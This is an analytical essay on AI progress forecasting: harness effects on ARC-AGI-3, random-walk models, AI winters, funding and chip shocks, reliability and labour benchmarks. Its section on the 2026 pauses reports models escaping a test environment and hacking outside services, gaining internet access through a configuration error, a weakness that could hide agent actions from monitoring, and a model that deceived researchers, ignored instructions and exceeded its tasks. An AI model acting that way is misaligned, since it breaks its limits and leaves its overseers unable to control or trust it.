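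Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the test is for. *ARC-AGI-3* rightly rejects harnesses that people build for particular games, since in one experiment such a harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. But the two features in the adapter are general. OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but it still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms.

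The adapter score is the closest example here to a moonshot of the second kind, in which one missing part completes a nearly capable system. The missing part was a setting that already existed. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that even the older Opus 5 nearly saturates the benchmark with the developer's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up on the private games, most of the ability already existed in July.

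A score near 100% doesn't make Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it does. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most work. Human scores are also lower than "humans can solve 100%" implies. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because many testers didn't finish or took more actions than the baseline.

AI Impacts studies discontinuities partly because a large one could give a single developer a decisive lead. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's lead lasted about six weeks. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. ARC Prize doesn't state which harness was used for these two scores, but its figure for Astra matches the adapter score.

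## The erratic path: booms, shocks and pauses

On the erratic path, AI progress speeds up and slows down from year to year because of money, shortages and politics rather than new ideas. AI still improves on average, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on both the average gain and the size of the shocks.

### A random walk with drift

The simplest exact version of this path is a random walk with drift:

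y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is capability in year t, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The drift, μ, is the average yearly gain. The shock, n(t), is a random number that averages zero over many years and has a typical size (standard deviation) of K. A shock of −5 leaves capability five points lower than it would have been, in that year and every later one.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They took the logarithm of each cost, put themselves at a date in the past, estimated the drift from the preceding few years, and compared the resulting forecast with what happened. If the model is right, the average squared error of such a forecast is approximately

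K² (τ + τ²/m).

Here τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The second, τ²/m, comes from past shocks, which make the estimated drift slightly wrong. The forecast repeats that error every year, so the accumulated error grows in proportion to τ, and its square in proportion to τ².

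Suppose the index has gained an average of 15 points a year over four years, with yearly noise of 5 points. The forecast gain over the next five years is 75 points. The expected squared error is 25 × (5 + 25/4), or about 281, so the typical error is about 17 points. The gain has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 58 and 92 points. Since 17 points is more than a year's progress, the forecast date for reaching a threshold 75 points away could easily be a year too early or too late.

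Even this assumes that the forecaster knows K. If K has to be estimated from m yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's full formula multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With only four changes, that factor is 3, and the typical error rises to 29 points, or about two years of progress.

The noise of 5 is invented but plausible. The best score rose about 13 points in the year to September 2025 and 17 to 19 the following year, depending on the edition of Epoch AI's scores. Two yearly gains are too few to establish how noisy progress is. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved fastest were also the most erratic, with yearly noise of roughly three-quarters of the drift. At that ratio, K would be about 11, and the five-year error would be about 37 points even if K were known. The comparison is loose, because the cost of a solar panel and a score on an AI index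 are very different measures.

### Shocks that last and shocks that pass

A steady trend with noise around it can look much the same on a chart. Its formula is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where the noise, e(t), affects only its own year. After a bad year, capability returns to the line, so the following year's gain is unusually large.

If an index starts at 100 with a drift of 15 a year, and the first year brings a shock of −10, it stands at 105 after one year under both models. The fixed trend then predicts 130 for the second year, while the random walk predicts 120. Under the random walk, the ten-point loss is permanent and delays every later milestone by about eight months. If the drift is known and the noise is 5, the fixed trend's error is five points at any forecast horizon, while the random walk's error grows to 11 points after five years and 16 after ten.

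For AI, the better forecasting model probably depends on the shock. If a company holds back a finished model for two months and then releases it, capability returns to the trend line. If nobody builds data centres for a year, the loss lasts unless companies later build faster than they otherwise would have. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk predicted costs more accurately on average than a fixed trend, especially over short periods, though most of their records were too short to test directly whether shocks last. They also found that good years tend to come in runs, as do bad years. These runs resemble booms and busts, and they make long forecasts less accurate than the simple formula suggests.

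Both models assume a constant drift, but the drift has changed. The index gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so a forecaster who relied on the old rate would have been 14 points too low after two years. With noise of 5 and four past changes, the formula gives a typical two-year error of about 9 points, so a miss of 14 is large but plausible. Some of the 53 technologies had similar trend breaks, and Farmer and Lafond concluded that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

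### Two AI winters

AI has already had two long slumps in funding and interest, which researchers call AI winters. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second began in 1987 and continued through much of the 1990s.

The first AI winter followed two damaging reviews. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists told the American government that machine translation had achieved little, and funding for it was drastically cut. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the whole field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of it had produced the major impact researchers had promised. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. The following year the American defence research agency, DARPA, cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year.

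Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Japan began a national programme to build a new kind of computer, and the American government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. In 1984 two leading researchers, Roger Schank and John McDermott, warned that enthusiasm had got out of control. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and finally to end serious research.

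The predicted fall in AI funding came in the late 1980s. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs, collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same software. New managers at DARPA cut AI spending at about the same time. Companies also found expert systems costly to maintain, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

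But serious research continued. In 1974 Paul Werbos described in his doctoral thesis how to train a neural network by backpropagation, which developers still use. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, the transformer's main predecessor. Computers also kept getting cheaper, because banks, offices and gamers paid for better chips whether or not AI worked.

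The AI winters probably delayed progress by less than their length, though nobody can measure by how much. A modern winter could do more damage to the inputs that AI research depends on. In 1974, a researcher could make important progress with a modest computer, but today's frontier models need data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars, and AI is now the main reason for building them.

### Who would stop paying

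In the 1970s, a few officials could cut off most of the field's funding. Today the money comes from customers, shareholders and lenders, and some companies depend on outside investors much more than others.

The largest cloud companies have profitable businesses to draw on. By mid-2026, their investment was already catching up with what those businesses bring in, so if investors deserted them, they could keep spending at about the present rate but couldn't keep raising it. The laboratories need several times as much money each year as the year before. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

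Specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips and rent them out, are less able to absorb losses. Many of them depend on Nvidia, which helps finance data centres that use its chips. Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) quotes a fund manager who attributes nearly all the new data-centre businesses in this "circular financing world" to Nvidia's backing. This arrangement amplifies both booms and slumps, because Nvidia can help more customers buy chips when sales are strong but has less to lend or invest when sales fall, which reduces customers' purchases further.

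In November 2026 investors changed their minds quickly about AI shares, for reasons unrelated to what AI models could do. The shares were already falling when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal. By 20 November Nvidia's share price was $124.50, about half its high for the year, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Three days later the board reinstated Huang, and the company's value rose by nearly $1 trillion in one day. Nvidia's shares lost almost half of that gain over the next two days.

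The scandal explains only part of the slump. The National's *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally* (2026) reports that investors doubted whether data centres would earn enough to justify their cost. Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen to about $77 by 24 November, below their original price of $83. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) points out that AI shares fell despite signs of strong economic growth. Rising interest rates and proposed tariffs also contributed.

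Lenders' doubts may matter more than share prices, because much of the building depends on debt. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reports that CoreWeave bonds issued in April and due in 2031 were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would make a 39% profit, plus interest, if CoreWeave repaid in full, so many lenders evidently thought it might not. Oracle also had to offer investors a growing interest premium over government bonds.

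Even so, this was a fall in prices rather than an AI winter. OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Companies also tend to finish data centres already half built. A real reversal in investment would show up first in orders for chips and new sites, and much later in the models.

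### Memory, power and export controls

AI developers can't always get chips or electricity quickly, even when they have the money. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a new memory factory takes years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. An earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan would therefore affect every leading AI developer at once and threaten overall progress more than a problem at any one laboratory would.

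A new data centre also has to connect to the electricity grid, and in crowded areas the wait can take years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site with gas turbines. Local opposition is harder to avoid. In the November elections the Democrats won control of Congress, and many of their new members had promised to resist data centres, as The National reports. A developer refused a permit in one state can move the project to another, so opposition will probably only delay projects and raise their costs unless many states refuse together.

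Supply can also grow faster than expected. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in a single quarter. A forecaster who counts only shortages and bans will be too pessimistic about the average.

Export controls affect which country leads in AI more than they affect how good the best model is. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, by the same estimates. On 24 November 2026, the American government put Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia, on a trade blacklist that stops it from buying advanced AI chips. Even if controls like this kept every such chip out of China, American developers could still improve the best models. Smugglers also evade the controls, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade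 data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. China is still more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

### The pauses of 2026

Accidents have already interrupted AI development. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then found early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

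OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored these abilities one project at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI said the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and released Astra the following week.

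Anthropic also had problems, and said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

A second pause came in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models, cut off their internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape the new restrictions. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disclosed that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched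 every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, so another pause would not be surprising.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

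The gap ended on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after it dropped GPT-6.1. By early December the companies were arguing less about particular training runs than about rules for everyone. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, this time setting out what legislation should contain. OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form.

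### Looking for the shocks in the index

None of these interruptions is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year until September 2026, when Astra set a record that Epoch AI now puts at 169. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The trend, extended from Claude Fable 5's score in June, gives about 168 for that date, so the new record came roughly five months ahead of trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but warn that it is only one data point.

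However, a pause of a few weeks would be almost impossible to see. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, and recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way. The table gives rough sizes for some hypothetical shocks. It uses the linear path's rule that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12 points, and assumes that growth returns to its old rate after each shock.

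| Invented shock | Lasting loss on the index | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All developers stop work for a month | 1.2 points | 1 month |
| Safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of everything | 1 point | 3 to 4 weeks |
| A memory shortage cuts training compute by a fifth | 1.2 points | 1 month |
| A war cuts training compute by half | 3.6 points | 3 months |
| Training compute doesn't grow for a year | 8.4 points | 7 months |

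The second row overstates OpenAI's actual burden. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, which is only part of the total.

Losing half the compute delays progress by only three months because the rule is logarithmic and compute has been growing about fivefold a year. This makes the linear path surprisingly resistant to accidents. A shock does far more damage if growth never returns to its old rate, or if a shortage of compute for experiments also slows the search for better algorithms. A year without growth in compute could then delay progress by nearly a year, and a permanent fall in investment would keep adding to the delay.

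Competition also hides shocks, because the index tracks the best model from any company. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind at 166. With rivals this close, a delay at OpenAI mostly means that another company sets the next record. No model beat Astra's score for almost ten weeks after its release, but that isn't unusual. The record OpenAI set with o1 in December 2024 stood for 15 weeks.

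The shocks' effects may also be delayed. Much of Astra's training took place before the August pause, so its score is weak evidence of the pause's effect. Runs that OpenAI delayed in August and September would have contributed to models released months later, and a data centre cancelled in late 2026 might not have opened until 2028. The pauses could still lower scores in 2027, though probably by too little to notice.

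The record since 2024 is steadier than most versions of the erratic path would predict. But investment rose throughout those two years, and no war or ban cut off the supply of chips. Progress on the index continued through small interruptions at individual companies, but it hasn't yet been tested by a large shock that hit all of them.

### Uneven skills and steady gains

AI progress is erratic when its pace varies widely over time. People often call it erratic for a different reason, which is that models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. A model that scores 80 at mathematics and 20 at planning is still progressing steadily if both scores rise by five points every year. Another model could be equally good at everything and still progress erratically, improving by nothing one year and 20 points the next.

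OpenAI's research agents are uneven across tasks. In its autumn update on research acceleration, OpenAI estimates that they succeed without help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These are the company's own measurements, and figures for two dates can't show whether the rise was smooth.

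*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of models on its own work. The models did not meet the standard for employees. This is evidence about which abilities are still missing, but it likewise doesn't show that progress had slowed or become less regular.

Uneven skills can still make progress look erratic when the tests change. If researchers replace a mathematics benchmark with one that requires planning, the imaginary model's score drops from 80 to 20 even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, a buyer who needs one particular skill may see years of useless models followed by a sudden success, even though the models' average ability rose by the same amount every year.

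## The perpetual-muddling path: AI improves but AGI stays out of reach

On the perpetual-muddling path, AI models keep getting better but always lack some important human ability. Steady improvement eventually crosses any fixed threshold, so people who expect muddling have to explain what would stop AI from reaching AGI.

### Shrinking gains and true barriers

The simplest explanation for AI improving without reaching AGI is that its gains shrink, but they have to shrink fast. Suppose AGI lies 50 points above today's best model on some scale, and next year's gain is ten points. If each gain is half the one before, the total approaches 20 points but never reaches it. If each year's gain is instead ten points divided by the number of the year (ten, five, three and a third, and so on), the total has no upper limit and passes 50 in year 83. After three years the two totals are 17.5 and 18.3 points,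 so nobody could yet tell which one leads to AGI. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows neither pattern, because its yearly gain hasn't fallen since 2024.

A total that never passes 20 points is a dead end in practice, even though each model is better than the last. If only one method has such a ceiling, another can replace it, as on the S-curve path. AGI stays permanently out of reach only if every method has a ceiling below AGI.

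Some philosophers have argued for a barrier of this kind. In 1961, J. R. Lucas based his argument on Gödel sentences, which are true statements that a formal system can express but can't prove. He argued that people can see that such sentences are true and machines can't. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that Lucas assumes a real computer program behaves like a logically perfect reasoner, when it may be more like a person, who makes mistakes and copes with contradictions. Nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human being, so nobody knows whether people would pass the same test.

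They treat another result the same way, a proof that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible situation. The proof doesn't rule out a program that outperforms everyone in every situation people will ever face. The human brain is an even bigger problem for these arguments, because it shows that a physical system can have general intelligence. The barriers worth taking seriously are practical, and they might take a very long time to overcome or cost more than anyone will pay.

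### A hundred steps at 99%

Reliability is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ.

| Success on each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps |
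| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

A user who tried single steps would hardly notice the difference between a model that gets 99% of them right and one that gets 99.9% right, but the first would usually fail at the whole task and the second would usually succeed.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls this problem a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that each extra nine takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added two or three more in five years.

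This is an argument against muddling, because each extra nine of reliability makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. If every nine takes the same effort and developers sustain it, task length grows exponentially, which is what METR has measured. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows tenfold in a little over 13 months. Karpathy himself expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like employees, and he called the remaining problems difficult but tractable.

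A rough example gives a similar answer. Someone who completes one step a minute takes 120,000 steps in a working year of 2,000 hours. To have a 90% chance of completing them all without a failure, a model must fail on fewer than one step in a million, which is about six nines of reliability (99.9999%). A model that starts at 99% needs four more nines. Adding them would take seven to ten years at Tesla's pace, or about four and a half at the pace of METR's time horizon.

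Perpetual muddling requires each additional nine of reliability to take longer than the last. If the first nine took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, four nines would take 15 years and ten would take about a thousand. This could happen if the remaining errors came from rare, unrelated situations that developers had to fix one by one.

The formula also leaves out recovery. A model that catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes raises its reliability from 99% to 99.9%. But recovery doesn't help much when the model has misunderstood what the client wants, because it will check its work against the same misunderstanding. GPT-5's repeated failures on the same METR tasks look more like missing abilities than bad luck.

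### What an employee learns in six months

The missing ability that sceptics mention most often is learning on the job. Karpathy complains that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He compares what a model absorbs in training to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and what it reads during a session to working memory. Patel quantified the difference for one version of Meta's Llama 3, which kept about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) seen in training but 320 kilobytes for each token in a session, roughly 35 million times as much. The detailed memory normally disappears when the session ends, so the model starts its hundredth day in a job knowing roughly what it knew on the first.

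METR's time horizons partly hide this weakness because they compare the model with someone who is new to the project. An employee who has worked on it for six months is a tougher comparison and is still improving.

Much of what employees learn is also hard to put in a training set. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that organisations rely on a great deal of unwritten knowledge. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each company, and companies may not want to share the data.

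Developers can work around a model's poor memory by letting it keep notes. Better memory software alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games to near-perfect, so some of the apparent inability to learn was a fault in the surrounding software. But the games have fixed rules, while a job changes as customers and colleagues do, so this is only modest evidence that better notes will be enough for a job.

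The other commonly cited gap is in work that a computer can't score, where developers may have to wait a long time to learn which attempts succeeded. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play to master chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That process took more than two decades because safety limited each round. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo's driverless cars crowding into a parking lot at night and honking at one another incessantly. Engineers are unlikely to find that sort of fault without putting cars on real streets.

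Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to science and government. They argue that new knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and that societies won't let AI developers run those as fast as a chess program can play games. This seems right for medicine, but it's less clear that it matters for AGI. Human experts have to wait for the same trials, so an AI could match them without faster ones.

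### When the finish line moves

People may also keep AGI out of reach by changing what counts as intelligence. An expert quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *As AI becomes ordinary, we must understand the presumptions we are encoding* calls it a truism that a technology stops being AI once it works reliably. Machine translation was central to AI research in the 1950s and 1960s, but researchers rarely discuss it as AI now that it works. If people define intelligence as whatever machines can't do yet, AGI is impossible by definition.

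Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of this argument by applying it to work. Some definitions of AGI require a system to do all economically valuable tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't do, including work that didn't exist before. Automation therefore keeps changing the list of valuable tasks, which moves AGI, by these definitions, further away.

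Suppose AI can't yet do 40% of paid work. Each year it learns to do 30% of what remains, but people also move into new kinds of work that AI can't do at first, amounting to 3% of all paid work. The share AI can't do falls quickly, then levels off at 10%, where AI keeps learning but only as fast as people add new work.

That result depends on AI being slow to learn new work. If it learned 90% of the remaining work every year instead of 30%, people would be left with only about 3%. If it could learn a new job as quickly as a person, people would have no lasting advantage, so this argument relies on the same gap in learning on the job. A forecaster can also avoid the problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance. People can also lower the standard for AGI, as Brockman and Huang did when they declared AGI in September 2026 without offering a test.

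### Always twenty years away

The best-known argument for muddling is that AGI has seemed about 20 years away for as long as people have predicted it. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted AI no better than anyone else. They rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

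Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how a forecaster reached the date, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

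Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the habit of predicting AI in about 20 years seems strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI, who were presumably more optimistic to begin with. Published predictions may also differ from what most researchers believed. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists suggests that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

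Even a long record of failed dates is weak evidence that AGI will never arrive. It shows that forecasters had little idea when AGI would come, which is a reason to allow for both early and late dates. Many of the predicted dates also haven't passed yet. A 2012 forecast of AGI in 16 to 25 years, for example, means 2028 to 2037.

A single forecast that people keep updating allows a more direct test. In August 2025, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" was April 2027, 20 months away. Eleven months later, in July 2026, the median had slipped by 16 months to August 2028, which was 25 months away.

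If the date slips by s months every month, a wait of W months lasts W/(1 − s) months. A 20-month wait with a slip of half a month per month lasts 40 months. If s stays at 1 or more, the wait never ends. Over those 11 months s was about 1.5, and if that continued, weakly general AI would never arrive.

But the median forecast on Metaculus' stricter question moved earlier, from June 2033 at the end of October 2025 to October 2032 the following July, so the wait fell from more than seven and a half years to a little over six. If the weaker question's date had slipped because AI was failing, the stricter question's date would probably have slipped too. The weaker question's date may have slipped partly because a single system has to pass an odd mixture of tests, and somebody has to arrange them.

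### The thirty-four-year demonstration

Self-driving cars are a common example of a technology that is always nearly ready. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, an early Waymo car drove Karpathy around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. He then spent five years on the problem at Tesla and left before it was solved.

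Waymo eventually began selling driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and later expanded to other cities. In October 2025, Patel described thousands of cars driving themselves. Anyone who had concluded in 2018, after so many missed dates, that driverless taxis would never come was proved wrong within two years.

Karpathy disagreed in 2025 that this counted as success. He said there were still very few cars and the service was not yet economical. He also suspected that remote workers helped the cars more than passengers realised, though he admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. These remarks may no longer describe the service well. By "self-driving" he means a world in which people don't need a driving licence. Self-driving was still muddling along in 2025 by that definition, though a taxi passenger would have said it had arrived.

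Software should spread more easily than cars. Karpathy agreed that working with bits is far easier than working with physical things, and a company doesn't have to build a vehicle for each new copy of a model. Patel also argued that language models already have the basic perception and common sense that took self-driving engineers years to build. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because language models still make too many mistakes.

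But speed makes reliability harder to achieve. Patel estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent that made as many errors per line as a careful programmer, but wrote 50 times as much code, would make as many mistakes in about seven weeks as the programmer would in seven years. Karpathy thinks some of those mistakes, such as leaking millions of people's personal data, could do at least as much harm as a car crash.

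### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages, invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a better method, such as a language model, and innovation turns it into useful products. In adoption, people and companies decide to use those products. During diffusion, use spreads through society, sometimes forcing companies and laws to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in invention doesn't cause a sudden change in diffusion.

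Safety is one of the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a suspect will commit another crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, because people find it hard to foresee how complicated models will fail. Hospitals ran into this problem with a tool that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor already suspected the infection.

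The need to reorganise work is another limit. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had done little for measured productivity. It raised productivity only after factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, then trained workers differently and gave them more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same slow start with generative AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

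Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts AI adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons because trying a free chatbot takes much less commitment than buying a computer. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using reasoning models on a given day almost a year after OpenAI released them. Hours of use are a better measure of economic change, but both low figures are old for such a fast-moving field.

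The argument is about AI's effects, but it is easily mistaken for a claim that AI has stopped improving. According to the newsletter, interest in the essay surged after people found GPT-5 disappointing, which puzzled its writers. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so the quality of a new model, good or bad, shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis. The forum post *Is “AI as Normal Technology” a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. It reasonably asks how such a system would differ from AGI.

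Whether this future counts as muddling depends on whether AGI means a system that could do the work or one that is doing it. Under the first definition, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits any of the six paths. Under the second, AGI could be decades away even if the necessary model already existed.

The comparison with electricity is weakest for the most capable systems. An electric motor was useful only after factories changed, because it did something different from the steam engine it replaced. An AI that could join a video call, learn a company's habits and do a remote employee's job would need much less reorganisation. Laws and habits would still slow its adoption, but the essay's history of machines is a poor guide to how much. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to overcome these limits, since most of them lie outside the technology, but they acknowledge that they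 are more likely to be wrong if developers build it.

### Exam results and paid work

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks is more directly about capability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, so the score was weak evidence that GPT-4 could practise law. In their view, the easier a task is to measure, the less it usually resembles professional work. If they are right, test scores could keep rising while AGI stayed out of reach.

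The Remote Labor Index tests this with real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the "automation rate" as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

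| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (at the launch in October 2025) | 1.7% |
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 16.1% |

Launch scores in United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* show that the best system completed six projects to a professional standard in October 2025. Later scores in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* show that the best system completed about 39 by July 2026.

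Either side can cite these scores as support. The best agent fell short on five projects out of six, while leading models were close to saturating difficult mathematics tests. General test scores also predicted the results poorly. GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the standard GPT-5.5 completed well under half as many projects as Fable 5. Some of that gap may come from the difference between the two versions of GPT-5.5.

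But the low scores may be the bottom of the S-curve that benchmark scores usually follow. GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index and Fable 5 scored 162.5. If the index rises by 14 points a year, a logistic curve through their two automation rates reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% late that year. Two points can't establish a curve, and GPT-5.5 lies far from this one, so the calculation shows only that a 16% success rate doesn't imply a permanent barrier.

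The rise also weakens the claim that AI can't improve at work that a computer can't grade, since people judged all of these projects. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) found similarly broad progress. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. AI mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If AI were failing to improve at some essential ability, it would have to be one that these tasks don't require.

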